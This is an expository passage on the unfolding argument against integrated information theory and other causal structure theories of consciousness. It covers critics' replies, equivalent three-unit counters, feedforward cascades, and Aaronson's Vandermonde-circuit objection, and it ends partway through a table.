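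Mathematics establishes that a copy with the same outputs exists, but the claim that the copy feels nothing comes from IIT. In the zombie argument, the philosopher asks the reader to accept an unconscious duplicate as a premise. In the unfolding argument, the duplicate's lack of consciousness is instead a consequence of IIT, which Doerig and colleagues treat as a reason to give the theory up.

### Which theories the argument reaches

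Besides IIT, the unfolding argument challenges the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's *recurrent processing theory*. According to this theory, the first sweep of signals through the visual system, from lower areas to higher ones, is unconscious. Vision becomes conscious when higher areas send signals back and these interact with the cells that the first sweep activated. Supporters cite experiments in which activity in the primary visual cortex rises after about a tenth of a second if the viewer sees a figure against a background, but not if a mask hides the figure or the viewer is under anaesthesia. Doerig and colleagues respond that a feedforward network could report the figure just as a person does, and that this network would be unconscious under the theory even though its reports would provide no evidence of that.

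Doerig and colleagues exempt global workspace theory from the argument because they define the workspace by what it does, which is to broadcast contents to other processes. The loop-free version of the network does this too, so a supporter of the theory can call it conscious without contradiction. They also exempt higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in it, and theories that explain perception as the brain's prediction of its own input. Supporters of all these theories usually describe them with recurrent circuits. Doerig and colleagues acknowledge that the exemption would no longer hold if those supporters claimed that recurrence itself is essential.

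Whether a theory is exempt therefore depends on how it is formulated. Albantakis notes that Butlin and colleagues, in a 2023 review, count even recurrent processing theory as compatible with functionalism, as long as "recurrent" describes the algorithm and not the physical wiring. Conversely, global workspace theory can be read as a claim about how a system has to be built. Reformulating IIT cannot exempt it, because the theory identifies experience with the cause-effect structure of the physical units.

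The word "function" is also ambiguous. The premises concern input-output functions, which one can observe from outside. Broadcasting is a function in another sense, a role that one part of a system plays for other parts. Two devices can have the same input-output function even though their parts play different roles. A pocket calculator could find 7 × 8 by adding seven eights or by reading the answer from a stored table, and it would display 56 either way. If one cannot tell from a network's outputs whether it contains loops, one may also be unable to tell whether it contains a workspace, and then the argument threatens the theories that Doerig and colleagues want to protect.

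### Brain measurements as evidence

Johannes Kleiner develops this problem mathematically in *Brain states matter. A reply to the unfolding argument*. He proves that the argument's premises imply a much stronger result, that almost all theories of consciousness face the same difficulty as IIT. He then rejects the premise that excludes brain measurements from tests of theories, and shows that the argument no longer works without it.

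Doerig and colleagues rule out brain activity as an "a-priori" indicator of consciousness. Whether this is reasonable depends on how strictly one reads it. On a mild reading, it means only that researchers have to check a brain measure against reports before relying on it. Few would object to that, and most research already works this way. On a strict reading, brain measurements can never help decide between theories, and Kleiner calls this version unwarranted.

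The mild reading does not obviously rule out inspecting the two networks. Suppose researchers find a brain signal that accompanies reports of seeing in thousands of people. They could look for it in the feedforward copy, fail to find it, and conclude that the copy does not see. This conclusion is open to objection, because the researchers came to trust the signal when it agreed with reports, and the copy reports seeing without it. The signal's record in people does not settle whether to believe the signal or the report when they conflict. Without the strict ban, proponents of causal structure theories can gather evidence from people, but they need a further argument to decide whether the copy sees.

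Doctors use a brain measure called the perturbational complexity index to help assess patients who cannot respond. A researcher sends a magnetic pulse into the brain and records the electrical response at the scalp, and the index measures how varied that response is. Barrett and colleagues describe the response as varied and widespread in conscious people, but uniform and local in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in some patients with brain injuries. Ellia objects, in the doctoral thesis *IIT an empirically testable solution to the mind body problem*, that the unfolding argument commits one to a radical functionalism that cannot deal with patients who cannot respond.

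This criticism is only partly fair. Doerig and colleagues accept measures that correlate reliably with reports, and the index does so in people who can speak, so they can endorse its use in the clinic. Because they appeal to efficiency, they also expect it to work. The clinical case is also easier than the feedforward copy because a patient who cannot respond provides no report for the index to contradict, and the patient's brain is of the same kind as the brains on which researchers tested the index. The copy provides a full set of reports, all of which contradict the measure, and it is built differently from those brains.

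### Behaviourism and first-person experience

Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, reject comparing systems by input and output. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument*, a blog post about a draft of this reply, they accuse their opponents of methodological behaviourism, or building theories of the mind on external behaviour alone. They rewrite the premise about experiments so that two systems may have the same input-output function "except where conscious experience is concerned", and researchers can tell them apart by studying how reports are linked to internal mechanisms.

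The blogger, a functionalist, objects that this method still depends on reports, which are a form of output. An internal structure can serve as a sign of consciousness only if it matches the structure of another system whose behaviour has already convinced us that it is conscious. The objection is sound but incomplete. The exception added to the rewritten premise also presupposes that two systems with the same outputs could differ in experience, which is the point in dispute.

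The charge of behaviourism is accurate about the comparison in the argument's premises, but not about the views of Doerig and colleagues, who make the argument. A behaviourist holds that to be in pain is to be disposed to act in certain ways, while a functionalist holds that pain is an internal state with a particular role, which includes its effects on other internal states. Doerig and colleagues hold a kind of functionalist view, and they expect brain research to reveal the processes behind reports. But their argument compares networks only by their outputs, and a functionalist has no general reason to think that a network's outputs determine what happens inside it.

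Other critics object to the role of reports in the argument. Albantakis, who cites the philosopher Niccolò Negro among those who have challenged the premises, considers one problem particularly relevant: the argument does not allow first-person experience to validate reports. The case for allowing it is that an attentive person who looks at a bright picture in good light knows that they see it without relying on their own report. Researchers trust other people's reports in the same conditions because other people resemble them. On this view, the credibility of reports depends on experience. A theory that begins with the features of experience, as IIT does, is then not circular, because it rests on something outside the theory.

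Defenders of this approach also compare the feedforward copy with Blockhead, Ned Block's lookup-table machine. Blockhead converses flawlessly, but most people stop calling it intelligent once they learn how it works. Their judgement evidently depends on its internal organisation, so perhaps judgements about consciousness should too.

The comparison with Blockhead supports a weaker conclusion than the people who make it need. Blockhead seems unintelligent because its builder did all the thinking in advance and the machine only retrieves the results. An unrolled network computes its responses as the inputs arrive, using the same operations in the same order as the original, so it lacks the feature that makes Blockhead seem unintelligent. Treating the unrolled network as equally empty requires a reason to think that reusing the same units matters, and the Blockhead example does not provide one.

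### The answer of 2022

Three of the four original authors replied to their critics in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022). They agree that the main disagreement is about first-person experience, but deny that it can serve as a foundation for a science. They argue that science relies on measurement, and that nobody can measure pure experience except through reports, brain activity and the relationship between the two. They also refuse to treat first-person experience as ground truth, arguing that scientists must support their theories with data and cannot simply declare that they have the truth without it.

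The first half of this answer is compatible with much of what the critics say. If the relationship between reports and brain activity is legitimate evidence, researchers may investigate whether recurrent activity goes with reported experience in people. The two sides disagree about what gives a report its value. Herzog and colleagues can treat it as one measurement among others, while their critics think it has value only because there is an experience behind it, which they know from their own case. That knowledge does not extend to a device with different wiring, so it cannot settle whether the copy is conscious.

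Herzog and colleagues then argue that accepting IIT undermines the grounds for accepting it. If a system can produce every report of a conscious person without being conscious, then IIT implies that neither the level nor the content of consciousness has any causal power. They call this position "dissociative epiphenomenalism". If it is correct, nobody can trust reports of experience, including those on which IIT's axioms rest.

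A supporter of IIT can dispute the first step. A motor can turn a crank just as a hand does, but when a hand turns the crank, the hand is the cause. According to IIT, the complex that has a person's experience is made of the same brain cells that produce the report. Those cells cause the report even though a different mechanism could have produced the same words.

The rest of the objection is harder to answer. A feedforward copy of an IIT theorist would write down the same six axioms and declare that its own experience exists beyond doubt. According to IIT it would be wrong, but nothing in its text would reveal the mistake. The theorist can say that the original has the experience and the copy lacks it, but the copy would say the same. The axioms may still be true, and the theorist may still know them. But a reader has only a report of them, so in a public debate they cannot have the special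 authority they have for the person who has the experience.

### Whether the argument proves too much

A general objection to the argument is that science routinely infers hidden structure from outward signs. Two clocks can keep the same time although one has a spring and the other a battery, and nobody considers the difference unscientific, because opening the case reveals it.

The premises permit this, because they exempt measurements of a system's internal workings. The exemption is enough for clocks, because the mechanism is what one wants to know about. Opening up the two networks likewise reveals all of their wiring, but the question was which of them is conscious, and inspecting the parts does not show that. The unfolding argument therefore does not affect most inferences to hidden structure. For example, a psychologist can still use response times, errors and brain recordings to find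 out how people do mental arithmetic, because the method of calculation is what the psychologist wants to know.

The unfolding argument threatens anyone who identifies consciousness with a particular method of processing. Suppose that a stored table of responses, which contains no workspace, matches a person's behaviour throughout an experiment. Anyone who holds that consciousness consists in broadcasting through a workspace then faces the same choice as supporters of IIT. Either the table is conscious and the workspace theory is false, or the table is unconscious and no report could confirm that it is.

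Herzog and colleagues reply that the lookup table also has a workspace if one defines the workspace functionally. They add that no theorem shows that a system can perform the same input-output function both with and without a workspace. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) likewise defends functionalist theories against a broader form of the charge, which a later section discusses. Albantakis asks what behaviour would show that a lookup table implements a global workspace, and points out that nobody has developed a method for deciding this.

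Her question is a problem for the reply because the theory began as a claim about a process in which some contents gain access to a shared store and others do not. A table that retrieves one stored response for each history of inputs involves no such process. If it still counts as a workspace because its outputs are right, then "having a workspace" means little more than behaving as people do. A functionalist who wants to keep the original claim has to compare systems by their internal processes and not by their outputs alone. They could still favour the loop-free workspace over the table, since it passes contents on to other processes, but the reports could not justify this preference because they are the same in both cases.

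### From people to copies

According to the summary by SelfAwarePatterns, Tsuchiya and colleagues also argue that a theory can make some untestable predictions and remain scientific if it also makes testable ones. The blogger considers this their strongest point and concludes that Doerig and colleagues overstated their case. General relativity, for example, makes predictions about the inside of a black hole that no outside observer can check, and physicists take them seriously because the theory has passed other tests.

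Albantakis describes a similar route for theories of consciousness. Researchers can validate these theories only in healthy adults who can report their experiences, in conditions that leave little doubt about what those experiences are. A theory that explains the human case well would then apply to other systems.

Causal structure theories can fail such tests. If people regularly reported seeing a figure when no recurrent activity had reached their visual cortex, that would be strong evidence against recurrent processing theory. This is a real test only if the theory's supporters commit in advance to trusting the reports of healthy adults, including those that count against the theory. A supporter who answered that these people only seemed to see the figure would make the theory circular in the way Doerig and colleagues describe.

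A theory of consciousness's success in people is weaker support for applying it to the feedforward copy than a physical theory's success outside a black hole is for applying it inside. A healthy human brain has loops, broadcasts information, consists of living cells and produces reports. Because these features occur together, a theory based on any one of them can fit the same human data. The theories make different predictions about systems that have only some of the features, such as the feedforward copy.

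Probability theory makes the difficulty precise. Let S be the hypothesis that consciousness needs recurrent wiring, and F the hypothesis that the right function is enough. After a piece of evidence E, the odds between them are

P(S | E) / P(F | E) = [ P(S) / P(F) ] × [ P(E | S) / P(E | F) ]

Let E be the report of normal hearing from the person with the implant. The design of the implant guarantees this report under both hypotheses, so both probabilities in the last bracket are 1 and the odds do not change. An experiment that disrupts recurrent activity in an ordinary brain can give a more informative result, but it usually also changes the brain's function. The implant experiment would change only the wiring and keep the function fixed, so its outcome is known before anyone performs it.

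A test now in preparation faces nearly the same limit. IIT implies that cells that are silent but able to fire contribute to experience, while cells that an experimenter has disabled do not. Barrett and colleagues describe a planned comparison of the two conditions as a potential test of a core claim of the theory. If disabling the silent cells does not change the activity of any other cell, it cannot change what the person reports. If the report does change, other activity must have changed too, and supporters of other theories can use that activity to explain the new report. In practice, the two conditions are not perfectly matched, since cells are never completely silent. A detailed prediction about how reports will change could still favour IIT if rival theories had not made the same prediction.

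IIT's conclusion about the feedforward copy depends on strong claims that the evidence so far does not require. Barrett and colleagues distinguish *strong IIT*, which identifies experience in every physical system with the theory's quantities, from *weak IIT*, which looks for measures that explain and predict aspects of consciousness in particular experimental settings. The results with magnetic pulses fit both versions, and arguably global workspace theory too. Researchers have also measured only proxies of Φ, which share some of its properties but have no known mathematical link to its value in a brain. The unfolding argument does not count against weak IIT, because weak IIT implies nothing about feedforward copies.

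Strong IIT needs other support, and Albantakis proposes explanatory power. Her criteria for a good explanation include the range of facts it covers, its precision, its simplicity and its fit with other knowledge. IIT aims to explain both the presence and the character of experience, for instance why space feels extended and why time seems to flow. If it succeeded where its competitors offered no explanation, that would raise the odds of S before any evidence from the copy came in. This is a legitimate way to choose between theories that agree on the data, and scientists use it elsewhere. But the copy would also report that space feels extended and that time flows. It must be possible to explain those reports by what the copy's units compute, and the same computations occur in the person. IIT would then add an explanation of the experience to a complete explanation of the reports, and a critic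 who accepts only reports as data would see nothing left to explain.

Block identified a general form of this difficulty in 2002 and called it the harder problem of consciousness. If a machine shares our functional organisation but not our physical make-up, the shared organisation is a reason to consider it conscious and the difference in make-up is a reason to doubt it. People are the only certain examples of conscious beings, and they have both the organisation and the make-up, so the human case does not show which of the two should decide whether the machine is conscious.

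One response is to confine theories of consciousness to people, and to animals with similar brains, until there is some basis for going further. This protects causal structure theories from the argument but requires them to give up their universal claims, including IIT's claim that a purely feedforward system cannot be conscious. It also leaves brain implants as a borderline case. Researchers would accept the reports of a healthy adult with a single artificial nerve cell in the auditory cortex. A surgeon could then replace the remaining cells there one at a time without altering any report, and the restriction does not specify at which operation the reports would stop counting as evidence.

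## Three counters with the same state transitions

An unrolled copy needs more units than its original and matches it only for a limited time, so a supporter of IIT can point to real differences between the two. Albantakis and colleagues describe three networks that differ far less. Each has three ON/OFF units, one input and one output, and could run a tollbooth that opens its gate after eight coins. A coin turns the input ON and moves the network to the next of its eight states, and without a coin the network stays in its current state. When the count is complete, the output turns ON and the cycle starts again.

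The three networks are transition equivalent over any length of time and differ only in how they encode their states. All three begin with the patterns 000, 100, 010. Albantakis and colleagues scored them in state 100, using the 2023 version of IIT 4.0.

| Counter | φs of the whole | What it forms | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 ibits | one complex with six distinctions and many relations | 21.01 ibits |
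| Second | 2 ibits | one complex with fewer distinctions and relations | 3.64 ibits |
| Third | 0 | three separate complexes | low in each |

The third counter is not one system, for the same reason that no feedforward network is. The first two both have feedback, are single complexes and have equal φs, but the first has almost six times as much Φ. According to IIT, the first has more experience than the second and a different kind of experience.

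These scores are for steps when a coin arrives. When the input is OFF, each unit keeps its own state and no unit affects another. Under IIT 4.0, a system's effects are calculated with the background, which includes the input, held in its present state. Cutting the units apart at such a step therefore changes nothing, so all three counters have a φs of zero. Taken literally, the theory implies that the first counter is a conscious whole only at steps when a coin arrives.

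### The ordinary binary counter

The middle column below shows the sequence for counting in binary, with the least significant digit first. The right-hand column shows another coding of the same cycle, from Hanson and Walker's *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*.

| Coins so far | Binary counter | Counter with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
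| 1 | 100 | 110 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 110 | 101 |
| 4 | 001 | 111 |
| 5 | 101 | 011 |
| 6 | 011 | 001 |
| 7 | 111 | 100 |

In the binary counter, unit A flips at every coin, unit B flips if A was ON, and unit C flips if A and B were both ON. Each unit therefore depends only on itself and the units before it. B and C send nothing to A, so φs is zero for the whole system, but individual units can still be complexes. In state 100, for example, with A and the input ON in the background, B reverses its state and C keeps its state.

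This fits what Albantakis and colleagues say of their third counter, that influence runs one way from A to B and C and that it splits into three. One other network also fits. Of the 120 ways to complete a cycle that begins 000, 100, 010, only two are one-way chains, the binary counter and a network in which C flips when B was ON and A was OFF. Both have a φs of zero for the same reason. The third counter is almost certainly the binary counter, because Albantakis and colleagues took the tollbooth from Hanson and Walker, who used the ordinary binary counter for their one-way circuit.

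The counter in the right-hand column has loops. When its third unit is OFF, the first unit flips, and when the third is ON, the first takes the opposite of the second unit's state. The second and third units both depend in turn on the first. Hanson and Walker used the IIT 3.0 formula and found a positive Φ in all eight states. They had chosen the patterns at random, which rarely produces a one-way chain. Of the 5,040 ways three ON/OFF units can code a cycle of eight states, only 96 are one-way.

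### How to build a matching pair

Hanson and Walker (2019) give a general recipe in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*. They start from the states and the transitions between them, ignoring the units, and look for a *preserved partition*, a division of the states into blocks such that all the states in one block move to the same next block.

Even and odd counts form such a partition of the tollbooth's states, since every even count leads to an odd one and every odd count to an even one. One unit can record which block the network is in, and its next state depends only on its current state. The next partition must halve each block and also be preserved. It pairs 0 with 4, 2 with 6, 1 with 5, and 3 with 7. A second unit records which half the count is in, and its next state depends only on its own state and the first unit's. A third partition splits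 each pair into single counts. For *n* units, the recipe requires *n* nested partitions, each halving the blocks of the one before.

The result is a *cascade*, a network in which every component receives signals only from itself and earlier components. When the halving succeeds at every stage, the states of the cascade correspond one-to-one with the states of the original.

The smallest example in the paper has two units. The first turns ON if both units were ON (AND), and the second turns ON if at least one was (OR). States 00, 01 and 11 don't change, and 10 leads to 01. In the cascade, the first unit keeps its own state and the second turns ON if either unit was ON. Again, 10 leads to one of the other three states, this time 11, and those three don't change. Under IIT 3.0, the AND/OR network has positive Φ and the cascade has zero Φ.

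In the other example, a network of two XNOR units (ON when their inputs agree) and one XOR unit, with feedback among them, is functionally equivalent to a cascade. The cascade's first unit flips at every step and has no connection to the other two. The second unit keeps its state, and the third copies the second.

Both members of each pair have the same number of states, so a difference in memory cannot explain their difference in score. Oizumi and colleagues' explanation that evolution favours integrated networks because they need fewer parts therefore does not apply to these cases. Hanson and Walker conclude that selection for a task such as counting would not favour the integrated circuit. The tollbooth gives them further support that they do not mention, because its one-way circuit, which scores zero, has only six dependencies between units, counting those of a unit on itself, while the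 circuit with feedback has all nine that are possible. Hanson and Walker accept, however, that feedback and efficiency generally go together, so the evolutionary explanation can still hold for the tasks that animals face.

### Why a chain of switches cannot count to three

Many networks have no equivalent cascade of the same size. Hanson and Walker handle these with a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965, which says that a cascade of simple components can emulate any device with finitely many states. The cascade usually has more states than the original. Hanson and Walker infer that every system with a positive Φ has a feedforward version with a Φ of zero. Albantakis and colleagues cite the same theorem for a similar claim about discrete recurrent systems. Critics and supporters of the theory both make this claim, but it is too strong if the units are ON/OFF switches.

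A one-way chain of two-state units with no varying input, where each unit may link to itself, eventually repeats with a period that is a power of two. The first unit depends only on itself, so it either settles into one state or alternates, with a period of 1 or 2. Once the units so far have settled into a pattern that repeats every *P* steps, where *P* is a power of two, the next unit receives the same sequence of signals in every block of *P* steps. Its state at the start of one block therefore determines its state at the start of the next by a fixed rule. With two states, this rule can only keep the state, flip it, or send both to the same state. So the unit ends up repeating every *P* or 2*P* steps, and the period of the longer chain is again a power of two.

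Any output computed from the chain repeats whenever the chain does, so its shortest period must divide a power of two and cannot be three. The same limit applies to a tollbooth that should open at every third coin, because its input is also constant when a coin arrives at every step.

If three switches in a ring each copy their neighbour and only one starts ON, the ring cycles through 100, 010 and 001 forever. Under the 2023 formula, its integration (φs) is 2 ibits in each of these states. No one-way chain of switches, however long, can match this cycle indefinitely. Hanson and Walker concede that some computations with eight states need feedback if they have to fit into three units. The power-of-two limit goes further, because adding units to a one-way chain doesn't overcome it.

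A deterministic, reversible network of two-state units without input has a cascade of equal size exactly when the length of every cycle of states is a power of two. (Reversible means that no two states lead to the same next state.) The argument above shows that this condition is necessary, and Sylow's theorems in group theory show that it is sufficient. Hanson and Walker write that there seems to be no way to tell in advance whether a cascade of equal size exists, but the condition provides a test for this class of networks. Of the 40,320 reversible rules for three switches, 11,264, or about 28 per cent, meet it.

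In practice, this limit does little to weaken the critics' case against IIT. Sixty switches can form a binary counter, and an output that turns ON at multiples of three will be correct until the count runs out. At one step per millisecond, that takes about 36 million years, far longer than any experiment. Each added switch doubles that time, whereas unrolling over time would need new units for every step. But the tollbooth pair matched exactly and forever with no extra parts, and that result does not extend to every network, since the chain of sixty is larger than the ring.

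The result changes if a unit can have three states, because it can then count to three repeatedly by cycling through them, with no link except the one to itself. Krohn and Rhodes allow such components. In general, a unit with *q* states can multiply the period by at most *q*, so counting to seven requires a unit with at least seven states. A cascade that includes a counting unit and other units has a φs of zero as a whole, although the counting unit may be a small complex on its own.

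Whether that rescues the claim depends on what is inside the unit. A builder could make it from two switches, one of which turns ON when both were OFF while the other copies the first. They pass through 00, 10, 01 and back to 00, and they form a loop. The power-of-two limit guarantees that any version made of switches will contain one. In *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2008) insist on analysing a system into its elementary parts, so a builder cannot hide a loop by calling it a unit. In their example, two units have 2ⁿ possible outputs each and one copies the other, which seems to integrate *n* bits. But the units consist of *n* separate pairs of switches, so the whole system integrates zero bits. Applying the same rule to a three-state unit made of switches has the opposite effect, because it reveals feedback. A counter to three therefore has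 a permanent duplicate without loops only if there are physical three-state parts that do not themselves consist of interacting switches, and automata theory cannot show that such parts exist.

### Labels and wiring

The tollbooth pair needs no such parts, and Hanson and Walker base their main objection on pairs like it. They say the two circuits differ mathematically only by a permutation of the binary labels for the same eight states. In their view, a state gets its meaning from its causal relation to the other states, which the permutation doesn't change. Since Φ does change with the labels, they conclude that it must depend on something arbitrary. They propose that any measure of consciousness should give the same value to all systems whose states follow one another in the same pattern.

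Albantakis and colleagues reply that the labels follow from how the units interact, which an experimenter can discover by manipulating the units. This is easy to check with a smaller counter. Two units are enough to count to four, and both of the following codings work.

| Count | Chain | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 00 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 01 | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | 01 |

In the chain, A always flips, and B flips if A was ON. In the ring, A takes the opposite of B's previous state, and B copies A's. φs is zero for the chain and 2 ibits for the ring. If an experimenter turns B ON in each device at count 0, A's next state is unchanged in the chain, but in the ring A stays OFF when it would have turned ON. Renaming alone can't turn one device into the other, because the wiring would have to change.

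"Relabelling" has two meanings. The first is renaming, which means swapping the names of units or calling a unit's ON state OFF. Three units allow 48 such renamings, and none of them affects an IIT score, so the objection that Φ depends on an observer's choice of labels is mistaken. The second is assigning different physical patterns to the same counts, as Hanson and Walker's permutations do.

Hanson and Walker can still ask why the difference in wiring should matter to experience when the two devices go through matching states in the same order. They recognise that IIT defines the relevant differences by physical implementation, but they answer that this choice can only be accepted as an axiom, not tested. *Formalizing Falsification* turns their answer into a dilemma. If researchers judge consciousness by a device's states and their order, they have to judge both tollbooths alike, so IIT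 is wrong about at least one. If they judge it by how the device's units encode those states, they are using the feature from which IIT derives its prediction, so the prediction cannot fail.

This argument has the same form as the unfolding argument, but critics can't object that it compares only the devices' inputs and outputs, because the internal states of the tollbooth pair also match. They have to explain why differences at the level of single units matter.

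*Causal Composition* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2019) examines small reversible systems that cycle through all their states and finds that systems with equal dynamics can differ in how much their subsets of units specify about one another. The first two counters, which have equal φs but different Φ, differ in this way. The difference is physically real, but the paper gives no independent reason to think it is a difference in experience. That reason has to come from IIT's axioms or from the theory's success in explaining what human experience is like.

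Hanson and Walker's criterion has an awkward consequence in their second example. The first unit of that cascade has no connection to the other two, so someone could move it to another room. The three units would still pass through the same joint states as the original network, in which all the parts interact. A measure that depends only on the pattern of joint states must therefore treat the interacting network and the two separate devices alike. If the original had a single experience, that experience would have to survive when its basis was spread over two rooms with no signal between them. One can accept this, or deny that such a simple network could be conscious in the first place, but under the criterion, the absence of any connection is not a reason to say that there are two systems.

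They suggest group complexity as a measure that meets the criterion. It depends on a device's cascade form, not on how its circuit is built, so all three counters would have the same value. They admit that it seems much too simple to capture conscious experience, since it is a single number and doesn't describe what an experience is like.

*Formalizing Falsification* supports its argument with the claim that Φ stays the same whether a builder makes a circuit from AND, OR and NOT gates or from NAND gates alone, because only the rule for each memory unit counts. This is doubtful even on IIT's terms, since real gates are physical parts too. Balduzzi and Tononi consider a unit that turns ON only if all eight of its inputs were ON. Under the 2008 measure, the system scores 8 bits if that unit is treated as a single part, but 1 bit if it is built as a tree of two-input gates, because everything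 has to pass through a bottleneck. The published scores for the counters are for idealised networks of three units, so a physical tollbooth circuit, with its extra gates, could score differently.

### Adding noise

The three deterministic counters all have a φs of zero under the 2025 formula of Mayner and colleagues, which might seem to remove the objection. If every unit made independent errors, the counters would no longer match exactly, because an error in one unit would put counters with different codes at different counts.

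In the two-unit example, the problem returns when only one unit is noisy. If A errs one time in ten in both the chain and the ring, and B never errs, then from each count both devices move to the next count with probability 0.9 and to the same wrong count with probability 0.1. The chain still has a φs of zero because B sends nothing to A. The ring now has a small φs of about 0.15, which is −log₂ 0.9, the cap that the 2025 formula sets. Under the current version of the theory, one device is therefore still integrated and the other is not, even though their transition probabilities are identical.

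### Replays and predictions

A system can also show the same activity as another without any interaction between its parts. Balduzzi and Tononi describe four units that count in binary from 0 to 15 and start again. In one version, each unit works out its next state from its own state and those of earlier units. In the other, each unit repeats a stored list: the first alternates between OFF and ON, the second between two OFFs and two ONs, and so on up to runs of eight. Both versions go through the same states, but under the 2008 measure the interacting version scores 4 bits in some states and 0.19 bits in others, while the stored-list version always scores zero.

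The replay duplicates the counter less fully than the tollbooth circuits do. If an experimenter sets the interacting counter to 9, it goes on to 10, but the same intervention on the replay doesn't change how it runs through its lists. The replay also needs far more memory, because each unit has to keep its place in its own list. The lists have 2, 4, 8 and 16 entries, which allows 1,024 combinations of positions, compared with the counter's 16 states. A functionalist can agree with IIT that the replay lacks something, because it reproduces the counter's normal sequence but not how the counter would respond to being set to a different state.

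The interacting version in this comparison is an ordinary binary counter with one more unit than the one-way tollbooth. Balduzzi and Tononi used it in 2008 as their example of integration, but IIT 4.0 gives the same design a φs of zero. The results differ because the 2008 measure did not yet use one-way cuts. Balduzzi and Tononi also scrambled the order of the sixteen patterns, which required denser wiring, and found 4 bits of integrated information in every state. Their measure already depended on how a cycle was coded, but it separated integrated from non-integrated systems differently than IIT 4.0 does.

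Tanabe (October 2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, studies networks that agree only in a single prediction. In these networks, each unit copies exactly one unit, possibly itself, and no two units copy the same one. Each copy is correct with probability η. If all units are ON, it makes no difference which unit copies which, so all such networks give the same probabilities for the next step. Any quantity that depends only on those probabilities is therefore the same for all of them. Tanabe's example is expected free energy, which some theories of the brain use to rate predicted futures.

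Integration is not the same for all of them. With three units and η = 0.75, a ring has a φs of 0.4936 ibits under the revised formula, which Mayner and colleagues published in final form in April 2026. A network made of a pair that copy each other and a third unit that copies itself has a φs of zero as a whole. For a ring of *n* units that are all in the same state, Tanabe derives

φs = min { 2ηⁿ log₂(2η), −n log₂ η }

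The first term is the loss under the weakest cut, which always severs two links. It grows as copying becomes more reliable. The second term is the cap from the revised formula, which falls to zero when copying is perfect. For three units, φs peaks at 0.822, at a reliability of about 0.827. Larger rings can have a slightly higher φs, but none reaches 1 ibit.

The predictions for the two networks are the same only when all the units are in the same state. If only the third unit is ON, the ring will most likely turn that unit OFF and its neighbour ON, while the other network will most likely leave the third unit ON. Noise soon produces such states, so an observer could tell the networks apart by watching them for a while, without intervening. The result shows that predictions one step ahead do not determine φs, which is a much weaker conclusion than the three counters support.

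The second network has a φs of zero as a whole, but two of its parts have positive φs. The pair, taken alone, has a φs of 0.658, higher than the whole ring's, and the unit that copies itself has a φs of 0.415. Under the exclusion rule, the ring is one complex of three units, and the second network contains two smaller complexes, the pair and the single unit.

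## Simple circuits with very high integrated information

The tollbooth counters have a φs of a few ibits at most, so a supporter of IIT can accept that they are conscious to a very small degree. That answer does not work for a simple circuit whose score grows without limit. In May 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described such a circuit in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. It only multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix, yet a large enough version has a Φ above any plausible value for a human brain. Aaronson concluded that a high Φ cannot be sufficient for consciousness, though it might be necessary. Tononi accepted that simple networks of XOR gates can be conscious, so he and Aaronson disagreed about more than the calculation. The calculation still matters, because the formula has changed since Aaronson used it.

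### Influence across a division

Aaronson considers *n* units, each of which holds one of a fixed set of values, and a rule that gives their next state from their present one. Divide the units into two parts, A and B. To find how much A influences B, hold B at its present values, set A at random and apply the rule once. The *effective information* from A to B is the entropy of B's next state, which measures in bits how unpredictable that state has become:

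EI(A→B) = H(next state of B | A random, B fixed)

If B ignores A, this is zero. If B's next state is equally likely to be any of eight states, it is 3 bits. The integrated information across the division is the sum over both directions:

Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

The definition of Φ then has two steps. The first is to find the division with the smallest value of Φ(A,B) / min{|A|, |B|}, where |A| and |B| are the numbers of units in the parts. The second is to set Φ equal to Φ(A,B) for that division, without the correction for size. As in IIT 4.0, the first step needs the correction because splitting off a single unit would otherwise usually give the smallest Φ(A,B).

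### The Vandermonde circuit

In Aaronson's circuit, each unit holds a whole number from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by *p*. The next state is the present state multiplied by a *Vandermonde matrix*, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is *i* to the power *j* − 1. With *n* = 4 and *p* = 17, the rows are (1,1,1,1), (1,2,4,8), (1,3,9,10) and (1,4,16,13). This multiplication evaluates a polynomial, whose coefficients are the four stored numbers, at the points 1, 2, 3 and 4. Reed–Solomon codes, which correct errors on CDs and DVDs, use the same operation.

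EI(A→B) depends on the block of the matrix with the rows of B and the columns of A. The block's rank, *r*, is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. B's next state is equally likely to be any of *p*ʳ possibilities, so EI(A→B) is *r* log₂ *p*. For a large enough prime *p*, every block of a Vandermonde matrix has the highest rank its shape allows, which is the number of units in the smaller part. Both directions therefore give min{|A|, |B|} log₂ *p*, and dividing their sum by min{|A|, |B|} gives 2 log₂ *p* for every division. No system of *n* such units can have a higher value.

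The prime has to be large because a small one can make independent rows coincide in some columns. With *p* = 5, for example, the fourth row becomes (1,4,1,4), which matches the first row in columns 1 and 3. A prime guaranteed to work for a large Vandermonde matrix may be enormous. Coding theorists also use Cauchy matrices, which have the same property for every prime of at least 2*n*, so the construction does not need huge primes.

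Every division ties for the minimum, so the definition does not select one. Splitting off a single unit would give Φ = 2 log₂ *p*, and splitting the circuit in half would give *n* log₂ *p*. Aaronson found no rule for ties in Tononi's papers and concluded that Φ was undefined for this circuit.

### Repeating the rows

Aaronson removed the tie by using only the first *n*/2 rows of the matrix, each twice, with *n* a multiple of 4. In the small example, units 1 and 2 both use (1,1,1,1), and units 3 and 4 both use (1,2,4,8). Four units can be divided into two parts in seven ways.

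| Division | EI in each direction | Sum | Sum divided by size of smaller part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units 1 and 2 against 3 and 4 | 4.09 bits | 8.17 bits | 4.09 |
| The other two divisions into pairs | 8.17 bits | 16.35 bits | 8.17 |
| One unit against three (four divisions) | 4.09 bits | 8.17 bits | 8.17 |

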